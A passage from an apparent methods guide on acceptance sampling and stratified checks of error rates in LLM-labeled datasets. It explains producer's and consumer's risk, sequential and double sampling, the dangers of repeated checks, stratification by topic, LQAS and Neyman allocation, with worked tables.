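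Some annotation projects already use accept-or-reject rules without calculating either risk. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks people to judge videos, inspects a random 20% of each batch of human annotations. If more than 10% of the inspected annotations are wrong, a different annotator relabels the whole batch. The strictness of this rule depends on the batch size. If 20% of the annotations in a batch of 100 were wrong, the inspector would check 20, allow 2 errors, and pass the batch 17.6% of the time. At the same error rate in a batch of 1,000, the inspector would check 200, allow 20 errors, and almost never pass the batch.

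*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the industrial approach. It treats an expert's check of an annotator's preference labels as a statistical test with two quality thresholds and a gap between them.

### Finding the smallest plan

A computer can find the smallest plan by trying each permitted number of errors in turn. Klie and colleagues, whose 2024 paper recommended exact intervals for dataset checks, describe a search that dates from 1969:

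1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk within its limit. A larger one would reject too many good datasets.
3. Find the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. A smaller one would accept too many bad datasets.
4. If the smallest sample from step 3 is no larger than the largest from step 2, use it. Otherwise raise c by one and repeat.

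With an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 5% and a limit of 5% on both risks, the search goes as follows:

| Errors allowed | Largest sample for the producer's risk | Smallest sample for the consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 59 |
| 1 | 35 | 93 |
| 2 | 82 | 124 |
| 3 | 137 | 153 |
| 4 | 198 | 181 |

If the plan allows no errors, the sample must have at least 59 items to meet the limit on consumer's risk. But it can have at most 5 items to meet the limit on producer's risk, because a dataset with a 1% error rate has a 5.9% chance of producing at least one error in 6 items. The plan must allow at least 4 errors to meet both limits, and with 4 allowed, any sample of 181 to 198 items does so.

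*AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) presents a package for the statistics language R that runs this kind of search and plots the acceptance curve. Industry commonly sets the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%. For rates of 1% and 5%, those limits reduce the plan to 132 items with 3 errors allowed. Dodge and Romig got almost the same plan from a chart in 1929.

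### How close together can the two rates be?

The sample has to be larger when the acceptable and unacceptable rates are closer together. With both risks limited to 5%, the smallest plans are:

| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Items to check | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 89 | 4 |
| 1% | 5% | 181 | 4 |
| 5% | 10% | about 300 | about 21 |
| 2% | 5% | 386 | 12 |

The ratio of the two rates mostly determines how many errors the plan should allow. The ratio is five to one in the first two rows, and both plans allow 4 errors. The sample must then be large enough to contain about that many errors, so halving both rates roughly doubles the sample size. Which rate should count as unacceptable depends on how the benchmark will be used, but the calculation shows how large a sample each choice requires.

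A simple random sample of 386 items can distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5% one while limiting the risks of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the labels to 5% each. That is one item more than the usual 385 from Cochran's formula. *MedHal* (2025), which presents a dataset of about 800,000 items for detecting false medical statements, used that formula and checked 400.

Neither risk covers datasets whose error rates fall between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. With 386 items and 12 errors allowed, a dataset with a 3% error rate passes 62% of the time. This range is usually called the indifference zone because the researcher has in effect agreed to tolerate either verdict there. A researcher who does not want to accept a dataset with a 3% error rate should set the unacceptable rate at 3% and use a larger sample.

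### Does a plan need fewer checks than an interval?

Klie and colleagues introduced acceptance sampling to dataset annotation as a cheaper alternative to estimating the error rate, with savings of up to 50%. They compared the two approaches under two settings:

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Unacceptable error rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
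| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |
| Margin of the alternative interval | 1 point | 2 points |

They then tested the plans on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003 contains news text with the names marked, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences had an error, a rate of 6.4%. IMDB contains film reviews labeled by sentiment, and 499 of its 24,799 labels were wrong, or 2.0%. For each plan they drew 1,000 random samples and recorded whether each sample led to accepting or rejecting the dataset.

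The plans rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time under both settings, as they should. The strict plans gave mixed verdicts on IMDB, whose error rate is between the strict limits of 1% and 3%. Most of the relaxed plans accepted it, since 2.0% is almost exactly the acceptable rate. The number of items they required was:

| Dataset and setting | Fixed-size plan | Sequential plan with a cap, average | Interval, if the rate is acceptable | Interval, if the rate is unacceptable |
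|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 | 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 | 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 | 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 | 501 |

The last two columns use different guesses at the error rate, and the saving in sample size depends on the guess. Compared with the smaller interval-based sizes, the fixed-size plan needs 27% to 31% fewer items under the strict setting. Under the relaxed setting, it needs 3% fewer for CoNLL 2003 but 17% more for IMDB (305 items instead of 260). The large and consistent savings come from sequential plans, which let the checker stop early.

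Acceptance sampling and interval estimation guarantee different things, although Klie and colleagues write that they provide the same statistical guarantees. A sample of 260 is meant to estimate an error rate near 2% to within two points. A sample of 305 limits how often the researcher accepts a dataset with a 5% error rate or rejects one with a 2% error rate. If the margin were one and a half points instead of two, the estimate would need a larger sample, and the acceptance sample of 305 would look much smaller by comparison.

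The sample sizes also don't match the stated consumer's risks. For IMDB, the relaxed setting requires only 226 items at its stated 20% risk, with up to 8 errors allowed. The reported 305 items correspond to a 10% risk, and the strict sizes fit a risk of 5% rather than the stated 10%. The simulated plans were therefore stricter than stated, and the fixed-size plan would have compared better with the interval at the stated risks.

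A researcher can get both an accept-or-reject decision and an estimate from one fixed-size sample. After checking 386 items and finding 7 errors, the researcher can accept the dataset and report an estimated error rate of 1.8% with its exact upper bound.

### An accepted dataset can still be bad

A consumer's risk of 5% doesn't mean a 5% chance that an accepted dataset is bad, just as a 95% upper bound doesn't give the chance that a particular dataset is below it. That chance again depends on how many datasets were bad to begin with. If every dataset has an error rate of either 1% or 5%, the results are:

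| Bad datasets before the check | Bad among those accepted: check 59, allow 0 | Bad among those accepted: check 181, allow 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 44.1% | 31.5% |

In the last row, the plan with 181 items rejects 95% of the bad datasets, but nearly a third of the datasets it accepts are bad. The plan with 59 items has the same consumer's risk, but a larger share of the datasets it accepts are bad because it accepts fewer good ones.

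Dodge and Romig saw this problem in 1929. They wrote that a consumer would prefer a promise about the share of delivered lots that are unsatisfactory. But such a promise requires knowing how often the factory submits bad lots, which can change, so they chose a definition that holds regardless of that rate.

Klie and colleagues misstate the consumer's risk, β, when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable one "with a chance of β". Under their relaxed setting, where β is 20%, an accepted batch would then be good only 20% of the time, and lowering β would reduce that chance further. The mistake doesn't affect their sampling plans, which they calculate from the correct definition.

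Official documents have added to the confusion by calling both quantities the "consumer's risk". Göb and colleagues explain that ISO's vocabulary defines it as the chance of accepting a bad lot, while a 2012 guide from an international committee on measurement defines it as the chance that a lot is bad given the sample. They consider the first definition useful for designing a plan and the second useful once the inspector has the result.

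Calculating the chance that a particular dataset is bad requires a prior distribution, which describes how common each error rate was before the check. Göb and colleagues use a beta distribution and recommend fitting it to past inspections, or to experts' judgments if there are too few. Suppose earlier datasets from the same labeling model suggest a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Under this prior, the average error rate is 5% and the chance of a rate above 5% is 38%. The researcher updates the prior by adding the number of errors in the sample to the first parameter and the number of correct labels to the second. A sample of 59 labels with no errors lowers the chance of a rate above 5% to 1.8%, and 4 errors in 181 lower it to 2.6%. These figures are reliable only if the prior is, and the old datasets may be a poor guide if the model or prompt is new.

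### Stopping early

A checker following a fixed plan can sometimes stop early without changing the decision. If the plan allows 4 errors, a fifth means the dataset is rejected. In a dataset with a 10% error rate, the fifth error turns up after 50 items on average. But stopping there gives a less precise estimate of the error rate. Klie and colleagues follow older textbooks in advising checkers to always finish at least the first sample.

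**Double sampling** builds an early decision into the plan. The checker takes a small sample, accepts the dataset if the result is very good, rejects it if the result is very bad, and otherwise takes a second sample. To separate 1% from 5%, the following plan works:

- Check 102 items. Accept the dataset if at most 1 is wrong, and reject it if 5 or more are.
- If 2, 3 or 4 are wrong, check another 102. Accept if the total is at most 4.

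The producer's risk is 4.7% and the consumer's risk is 4.8%, about the same protection as the fixed sample of 181. The checker reviews an average of 129 items if the error rate is 1%, about 165 if it is 3%, and 141 if it is 5%, with a maximum of 204. Dodge and Romig found that in the most useful part of their tables, double sampling usually saved more than 10% of the inspection work and sometimes as much as 50%. They also noted that people like a plan that offers a second chance, although a second sample has its own costs.

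Sequential testing allows a decision after every item. Abraham Wald's 1947 test keeps a running score that compares how well the two error rates fit the results so far. With rates of 1% and 5%, each wrong label adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609, to the score, and each correct label adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041. If both risks are 5%, the checker rejects the dataset when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and accepts it when the score falls to −2.944.

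A checker who finds no errors can accept the dataset after 72 items, and each error delays acceptance by about 40 items. The checker can reject the dataset after finding two errors in the first 8 items or three in the first 48. On average, the check takes about 110 items if the error rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%.

The savings are smallest when the true rate is between the two limits, because the score then takes longer to reach the threshold for accepting or rejecting. In simulations by Klie and colleagues under the strict setting, the sequential plan needed an average of 92 items for CoNLL 2003, a clear case, but 462 for IMDB. Under the relaxed setting, with no cap on the sample, IMDB needed an average of 620 items, twice as many as the fixed-size plan. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the fixed plan's sample size and using its limit on errors to decide. A bad dataset can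 then pass either early or at the cap, so a careful researcher would recalculate the risks of accepting a bad dataset and rejecting a good one under the combined rule.

Early stopping has to be part of the plan from the start. Suppose a checker recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every item and accepts the dataset as soon as the bound drops below 5%. This can happen at 59 items with no errors, at 93 with one, at 124 with two, and so on. Each bound is correct for a sample of fixed size, but a bad dataset gets a new chance to pass each time:

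| Items checked so far | Chance that a dataset with a 5% error rate has passed |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 11.7% |

By item 181, the consumer's risk is more than twice what the checker intended, and it keeps growing if the check goes on.

**Anytime-valid methods** solve this by using wider intervals. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval, from the first item to the last, contains the true value. So the checker can look at the result at any time and stop for any reason.

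*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, which estimates the average human label in a stream of items. Language models judge every item, and people are more likely to review items where the human verdict is hard to predict. Every item has some chance of review, and the method gives more weight to reviewed items that were unlikely to be selected, so the selection doesn't bias the estimate. To estimate an error rate this way, a researcher would count a human rejection of the machine label as 1 and an approval as 0.

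On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide. This was 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method, which also allows stopping at any time. A fixed random sample needs at most 385 items for a 95% interval of about that width, so being able to stop at any time seems to require many more labels. This option is most useful when labels keep arriving and the length of the check isn't known in advance. For a finished benchmark of a few thousand items, a double plan is simpler and probably needs fewer labels.

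### Trying again after a failed check

Suppose a researcher considers an error rate of 10% unacceptable and accepts a dataset only if a sample of 29 items contains no errors. A dataset with that error rate passes 4.7% of the time. If the researcher draws a new sample after each failure, the chance that the dataset passes within five tries is 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵, or about 21%. Within 15 tries, the chance is about 51%.

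The same happens if the researcher changes the prompt and relabels the dataset between tries without making the labels more accurate. Each version has a 4.7% chance of passing, and a paper that reports only the last check will show a clean sample of 29. Plans that allow no errors make repeated tries more likely, because they reject so many good datasets that a researcher can reasonably suspect bad luck.

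One remedy is to fix the number of tries in advance and divide the risk among them. For five tries with a total risk of 5%, each check can have a risk of 1%, which requires 44 items with no errors instead of 29. If the dataset hasn't changed, the failed check is still evidence, so it is better to keep its errors in the count and extend the sample under a double-sampling plan chosen beforehand.

If the labels have changed, the new version needs a fresh random sample. Researchers often use the errors they find to improve the prompt, which makes the old sample an unfair test. The new prompt may get those 29 items right because the researcher wrote it with them in mind.

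### Correcting the errors in the sample

Correcting the wrong labels found in a check improves the dataset very little, because most of the errors are in items that nobody checked. In a dataset of 3,000 labels with 240 errors, a random check of 100 finds 8 errors on average. Correcting them leaves 232, and the error rate falls from 8% to 7.7%. In general, correcting the errors in a random sample of n items from a dataset of N lowers the error rate from p to p(1 − n/N) on average, so a check of 386 items in the same dataset would still leave an error rate of about 7%.

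A paper can therefore report that its authors corrected every error they found even though about 97% of the errors remain. Rechecking the corrected sample would show an error rate of zero but would give no information about the other 2,900 labels.

In the Bell System, correction worked because inspectors checked every piece in each lot that failed. Dodge and Romig calculated the effect for lots of 1,000 pieces, with one defect allowed in a sample of 145. Whatever the incoming defect rate, the average rate after inspection never exceeds 0.5%. Lots with few defects need little correction, and lots with many usually fail and are fully inspected. If the inspectors had corrected only the sampled pieces, 85.5% of the defects would have remained on average. The calculation assumes that inspectors never overlook a defect.

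Reviewing a whole dataset by hand is rarely practical, but a researcher can still use the errors in the sample to improve the labels if those errors have a common cause. If most of them involve the label "professionalism", for example, the researcher can rewrite the definition of that value, have the model relabel every item where it might apply, and then draw a new sample from the whole dataset.

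## What does stratifying by topic change?

Dividing a check among a dataset's topics hardly changes what it can show about the whole dataset, but bounding the error rate in every topic requires checking many more items. In a dataset of 17 topics with 80 items each, finding no errors in 58 random items rules out an overall error rate of 5%. Ruling out 5% in every topic requires checking at least 714 items, more than half the dataset, and finding no errors.

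The examples below use this shape because it is that of DailyDilemmas, the dataset by Chiu and colleagues.

### Strata and weights

To draw a stratified sample, a researcher divides the dataset into parts, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Every item must belong to exactly one stratum. A stratum's weight w is its share of the dataset, so a topic with 900 of 3,000 labels has a weight of 0.3. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is the weighted average of the strata's own error rates:

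p̂ = Σ wⱼ × kⱼ/nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of items checked in stratum j and kⱼ is the number of errors among them. Suppose a checker reviews 40 items from each of three topics of different sizes:

| Topic | Labels | Weight | Errors in 40 items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 1,500 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Work | 900 | 0.3 | 4 | 10% |
| Friendship | 600 | 0.2 | 4 | 10% |

The weighted estimate is 6.25%. Dividing the 9 errors by the 120 items gives 7.5%, which is too high because family dilemmas make up half the dataset but only a third of the sample.

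Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the checks equals its share of the dataset. The same 120 checks would be split into 60 on family, 36 on work and 24 on friendship. Every item then has the same chance of selection, and the weighted estimate equals k/n.

Sampling equal numbers of items from strata of different sizes can make the overall estimate much worse. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated human checks of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions. They stratified the answers by the model's stated confidence, which gave strata of very different sizes. With 200 checks, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when the checks were split equally among strata and by 2.46 points when they were split in proportion to stratum size. By the standard formula, a simple random sample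 of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split did worse than not stratifying.

### The overall bound from a clean sample

Suppose a checker finds no errors in a proportionally allocated sample. If topic j has an error rate of pⱼ and receives n × wⱼ of the n checks, the chance of this result is

Π (1 − pⱼ)^(n × wⱼ) = [Π (1 − pⱼ)^wⱼ]ⁿ

The expression in square brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the topics' accuracies. A geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary mean, which here is 1 − p, the accuracy of the whole dataset. The chance of a clean sample is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance for a simple random sample. The two are equal when every topic has the same error rate. A researcher who doesn't know where the errors are has to allow for this case, so the upper bound is still 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

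This formula assumes sampling with replacement, but the result is almost identical without it. A stratified sample of 12 clean items from each of the 17 topics, or 204 in all, rules out 19 wrong labels in the dataset but not 18, and so does a simple random sample of 204 clean items. Both put the upper bound at 1.3%.

Stratifying helps catch errors concentrated in one topic. If a single topic contained all 19 wrong labels, a stratified sample would miss them all 2.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a simple random sample. But this doesn't tighten the bound, since the 19 errors could instead be spread across 17 topics.

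### How much the estimate improves

When the sample contains errors and the researcher wants to estimate their rate, proportional allocation can help. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, give the variance of the stratified estimate for sampling with replacement:

p(1 − p)/n − (1/n) × Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − p)²

The first term is the variance for a simple random sample. The second is the gain from stratifying, which depends on how far the topics' error rates are from the overall rate. If all the topics have the same rate, the gain is zero.

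The table shows the gain for a sample of 12 items per topic when 5% of the dataset's labels, or 68 of them, are wrong. The rows differ only in how the wrong labels are distributed among the topics.

| Wrong labels by topic | Change in variance, with replacement | Change in variance, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in every topic | none | +1.2% |
| 2 in eight topics, 4 in one, 6 in eight | −1.2% | −0.1% |
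| None in eight topics, 4 in one, 8 in eight | −5.0% | −3.8% |
| 2 in sixteen topics, 36 in one | −21.1% | −20.1% |

Even if half the topics had no errors and nearly all the rest had an error rate of 10%, stratifying would save the checker only about eight of 204 items. In the last row, where 45% of one topic's labels are wrong, stratifying lowers the standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 1.3. Topic probably doesn't separate right labels from wrong ones well. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, proportional allocation reduced the variance by about a fifth, but they stratified by the model's confidence, which tracked its accuracy.

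The top row shows a small loss of precision. Sampling without replacement improves precision more as the sample grows, so splitting one sample of 204 into 17 samples of 12 loses part of that gain. For m topics of equal size, Klaassen and Lenstra show that stratifying under proportional allocation multiplies the variance by at most (N − 1)/(N − m), which is 1.012 here. They quote an earlier statistician who called such losses "an academic curiosity".

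*Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) has an example with a larger sampling fraction. Two counties each have 50 precincts, one of which has a badly wrong count. A simple random sample of 80 precincts misses both wrong counts 3.8% of the time, compared with 4% for a sample of 40 from each county.

Stratifying is still worth doing, because it takes almost no extra work and keeps any topic from going nearly unchecked. A simple random sample of 204 would usually include anywhere from 6 to 18 items from a given topic.

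### A guarantee for one topic

Checking about 200 items covers about 12 per topic. If all 12 labels are right, the binomial upper bound on that topic's error rate is 22%. The topic has only 80 items, and accounting for that lowers the bound to 20%, or 16 wrong labels. If one of the 12 labels is wrong, the binomial bound is 34%.

To rule out an error rate of 5% in one topic, the sample has to rule out 4 wrong labels among 80. If the checker reviews 42 items, 38 remain unchecked, and the sample is clean only if all 4 wrong labels are among those 38:

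38/80 × 37/79 × 36/78 × 35/77 = 4.7%

With 41 items, the chance is 5.2%, which is too high. So the checker needs 42 clean items, compared with 59 in a topic with many thousands of items.

Small strata are easy to overinterpret. To check GPT-5's labels, Morin and Marttinen Larsson divided 1,454 sentences proportionally among about 85 combinations of decade and genre, an average of 17 sentences each. At least half of the strata had no errors, and the lowest accuracy in any stratum was 91.3%. The overall accuracy of 99% is well supported, but finding no errors in 17 sentences is consistent with an error rate of up to 16%. An accuracy of 91.3% could come from 2 errors in 23 sentences, for which the upper bound on the error rate is 25%.

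The stratum with the most observed errors may not have a higher true error rate than the others. If 14 errors fell at random into 85 equal strata, at least two would land in the same stratum about two thirds of the time. A researcher who suspects a particular topic should therefore name it before the check and give it its own sample of 42.

### A guarantee for every topic

Checking 42 items in each of the 17 topics takes 714 checks. Whether this is enough depends on what the researcher wants to report.

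Suppose the researcher judges each topic separately and reports that its error rate is below 5% if its sample contains no wrong labels. If each of the 17 topics had 4 wrong labels, each would have a 4.7% chance of wrongly passing. The chance that at least one passed would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁷, or 56%.

As with repeated tries, the remedy is to divide the permitted risk, here among the verdicts. This is called the Bonferroni method, and it works because the chance that at least one of several mistakes occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With 17 topics and a total risk of 5%, each topic can therefore have a risk of 5%/17, or 0.294%. A sample of 60 from a topic with 4 wrong labels is clean 0.306% of the time, which is slightly too often. With 61 items, the chance is

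19/80 × 18/79 × 17/78 × 16/77 = 0.245%

The researcher needs 61 clean items per topic, or 1,037 of the dataset's 1,360. At that point it would be simpler to check everything. A weaker guarantee is cheaper:

| Rate to rule out | Clean items for one topic | Total for 17 topics | Clean items per topic for joint verdicts | Total for 17 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 221 | 23 | 391 |
| 10% | 24 | 408 | 40 | 680 |
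| 5% | 42 | 714 | 61 | 1,037 |

The smaller totals are enough if the researcher accepts the dataset only when every topic passes and otherwise makes no claim about any of them. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colorfast and fire-resistant. Each test can use the full 5% risk, and the risk of accepting a product that fails any standard is still at most 5%. If one topic is bad, the dataset can pass only if that topic passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other topics to pass can only make acceptance less likely.

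But this rule rejects many good datasets. Suppose only five labels in the dataset are wrong, each in a different topic. The overall error rate is 0.4%, but each affected topic has a 52.5% chance of failing, so the dataset passes only 2.4% of the time. Allowing one error per topic would solve this, but the sample would have to grow to 60 items per topic, or 1,020 in all.

### Lot quality assurance sampling

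Health agencies often need to judge many small areas on a limited budget. In lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS), surveyors apply an acceptance plan to each area separately, passing or failing the area based on how many people in a small sample meet the standard.

*New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* (Hund, 2014) describes a survey of whether mothers in seven areas of Nepal could correctly prepare a rehydration drink. Surveyors sampled 19 mothers per area and passed the area if at least 10 succeeded. Under this rule, an area would pass 8.7% of the time if 35% of its mothers could prepare the drink, and fail 8.7% of the time if 65% could. Five of the seven areas passed.

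With such small samples, the acceptable and unacceptable rates have to be far apart, which leaves a wide indifference zone between them. Using a plausible guess at how much the areas differed, Hund calculated that an area that passed had only a 73% chance of having reached the program's 65% target. An area that failed had a 96% chance of having missed it.

Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012), in *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, used LQAS on a problem closer to label checking. Supervisors of HIV clinics had been comparing every patient's treatment card with the clinic's register. The study tested a rule that had them compare 76 random records per clinic and review the rest only if they found 7 or more discrepancies. The rule treated 95% agreement as good and 85% as bad.

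Across 19 clinics, the rule would have cut the review time from 28.5 hours to about 8. It passed all 16 clinics with at least 95% agreement, failed the one clinic below 85%, and passed one of the two in between. But errors at the clinics that passed would have stayed in the registers. The registers undercounted patients on one alternative drug regimen by 9.7%, both without any review and with LQAS. A stricter rule reduced the undercount to 3.1% but required more than 13 hours of review.

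Three of the clinics had fewer than 76 patients, so supervisors reviewed all their records. The same plan would save almost no checking on a topic with 80 items. A plan for topics of this size needs a wider gap between the acceptable and unacceptable error rates. If 5% is acceptable, 20% is unacceptable, and the risks of failing a topic at the first rate and passing one at the second can each be up to 10%, the smallest plan is to check 23 items per topic and pass the topic if at most 2 are wrong.

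| Wrong labels among 80 | Error rate | Chance that the topic passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 93% |
| 8 | 10% | 58% |
| 12 | 15% | 26% |
| 16 | 20% | 9% |

The check uses 391 items, about as many as the usual 385 for a simple random sample, and the researcher can combine them into an estimate for the whole dataset. The plan is good at finding topics with very high error rates, but a topic with a 10% error rate passes more often than not. It also raises false alarms. If all 17 topics had an error rate of 5%, at least one would fail 71% of the time. When a topic fails, it makes sense to review its other 57 items, which is manageable if only one or two topics fail.

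### Pooling topics

A researcher who can't check separate samples of this size can combine similar topics. Suppose four topics with 320 items in total form one group, and the checker finds no errors in 48 of them, 12 from each topic. The upper bound for the group is then 17 wrong labels, or 5.3%. This bound applies only to the group as a whole, and one topic could still have 16 wrong labels among its 80 items, or 20%.

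A hierarchical model treats the topics' error rates as draws from a common distribution and uses the results from every topic to estimate that distribution. The estimate for each topic then falls between its own sample's error rate and the average for all topics.

Suppose the common distribution is the beta distribution used earlier as a prior, with parameters 1 and 19. For a topic with no errors in 12 items, the estimated error rate is then 3.1%, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 9.2%. The topic's own sample would give a bound of only 22%. The bound from the model is lower because we assume that this topic resembles the others.

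That assumption is least reliable for an unusual topic, which is often the one the researcher most needs to find. If a topic's true error rate is 25%, a sample of 12 will contain 3 errors on average. With 3 errors, the statistical model estimates a rate of only 12.5%, because it treats much of the excess as chance. If the researcher already knows that the labeling model handles some topics badly, such as religious duties, those topics shouldn't share a distribution with the rest.

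The common distribution is also hard to estimate. Hund's version assumes many independent areas and no prior knowledge of how they differ, and Hund warns of substantial bias when the samples are small. For the seven areas in Nepal, three methods put the share of areas with rates between 35% and 65% at 34%, 37% and 43%. The 43% estimate had a standard error of 19 percentage points.

A sample with no errors gives the least information about how much error rates differ between topics. If 12 sampled items from each of the 17 topics contain no errors, the topics look uniform, but the same result would occur 18% of the time if one topic had 10 wrong labels and the others had none. The model's limits for each topic then depend almost entirely on the researcher's assumption about the spread between topics. A paper that uses such a model should state that assumption and print each topic's own n, k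 and exact bound next to the model's estimate.

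## Does checking more of the difficult items help?

Checking more of the difficult items makes the estimated error rate more precise, but it raises the upper bound when the checker finds no errors. Suppose a fifth of a dataset is hard, with an error rate of 20%, and the rest is easy, with an error rate of 2%. Dividing 200 checks between the two groups in the best way estimates the overall error rate as precisely as a simple random sample of 287. But if a researcher splits 100 checks equally between easy and hard items and finds no errors, the upper bound is about 4.7%, compared with 3.0% for a simple random sample of 100.

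### Which items are difficult?

The researcher has to sort the items into strata before anyone checks them, so an indicator of difficulty must be available for every item in the dataset.

The labeling model's own confidence is the easiest sign of a difficult item to obtain. Choi and colleagues asked each model for the probability, from 1 to 100, that its answer was correct. On a benchmark of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by 59.6 percentage points. Confidence can still be useful for stratifying, because the strata only need to have different error rates. A model that reports 99% confidence for some labels and 90% for others may be wrong about both figures but still make mistakes more often in the second group.

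Another sign of a difficult item is disagreement between models. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of how models' moral judgments respond to pressure, separated out the items on which at least 7 of 9 models gave the same answer, whether or not it matched the benchmark's. But *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports twelve texts on which at least 80% of the models took one side and more than 80% of the human annotators took the other. Sorting by agreement would put such texts among the easy items, which is one reason to keep checking the easy items too.

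Some datasets also come with earlier human votes. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups moral dilemmas by how much people agreed about them, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models can look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. Disagreement among people is a natural sign of difficulty when the label is a moral verdict, but a weaker one when the label names a value, since people who disagree about whether to lie for a sister may all label the value as loyalty.

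Whatever sign is used to mark items as difficult, it can't depend on the results of the check. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, allow strata based on the machine's predictions or anything else known about every item, but not on the human verdict. Suppose a checker finds 3 errors in 50 easy items and 10 in 50 hard ones, which gives a weighted estimate of 8.8%. The checker then decides that the 3 wrong easy items were hard and moves them to the hard stratum. The easy sample now has no errors, and the estimate falls to 4.9%. But unchecked items with the same kind of mistake are still in the easy stratum, and the new estimate doesn't count them.

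### Neyman allocation

The rule for dividing checks most efficiently carries the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. When sampling is with replacement, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²/nⱼ, with σⱼ = √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of a single verdict in stratum j. One more check in that stratum lowers the variance by about wⱼ²σⱼ²/nⱼ². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a check there improves the estimate. The best division is therefore the one where the gains are equal, which means that wⱼσⱼ/nⱼ is the same everywhere:

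nⱼ = n × wⱼσⱼ / Σ wᵢσᵢ

The variance is then (Σ wⱼσⱼ)²/n. For the dataset with easy and hard items, the calculation is:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Error rate, p | 2% | 20% |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| w × σ | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| Share of the checks | 58% | 42% |
| Checks out of 200 | 117 | 83 |

The overall error rate is 5.6%, and the three designs compare as follows:

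| Design | Variance × n | Standard error, 200 checks | Simple random sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.0529 | 1.63 points | 200 |
| Proportional allocation | 0.0477 | 1.54 points | 222 |
| Neyman allocation | 0.0369 | 1.36 points | 287 |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by 10% and Neyman allocation cuts it by 30%.

A hard label is ten times as likely to be wrong as an easy one, but the rule makes a hard item only 2.9 times as likely to enter the sample, because σ grows roughly with the square root of the error rate. A researcher can easily oversample hard items too much. Using 160 of the 200 checks on them would make the variance 34% larger than for a simple random sample.

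Hard items may also take longer to check. To get the most precision from a fixed amount of time, the researcher divides each stratum's wⱼσⱼ by the square root of the time per item. If hard items take four times as long as easy ones, their share of the checks falls from 42% to 26%.

The possible gain depends on how much the standard deviations differ. If one stratum's σ is r times the other's, Neyman allocation can reduce the variance by at most ((r − 1)/(r + 1))² compared with proportional allocation, however large or small the strata are. With an error rate of 2% among the easy items, the limits are:

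| Error rate among hard items | Largest possible cut in variance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 30% | 28% |

Checking more of the difficult items is worthwhile only if the sign of difficulty predicts label errors very well. If it only separates labels with a 2% error rate from labels with a 5% error rate, unequal allocation is hardly worth the effort.

### When the guess about difficulty is wrong

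Neyman allocation requires knowing the error rate in each stratum, which is what the check is meant to measure. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the same problem in surveys that combine human and machine answers, where the required variances are unknown before data collection.

One solution is a small pilot check, but it can estimate σ poorly. At an error rate of 2%, a pilot of 20 easy items finds no errors 67% of the time. The estimated σ for easy items is then zero, so the formula assigns every remaining check to the hard items. According to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), Cai and Rafi showed in 2024 that noise from a small pilot can make the allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

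A wrong guess can also reduce precision. If both strata had an error rate of 5.6%, the split of 117 and 83 would make the variance 19% larger than under simple random sampling. Klaassen and Lenstra prove that when strata have equal rates and sampling is with replacement, any non-proportional allocation does worse than simple random sampling.

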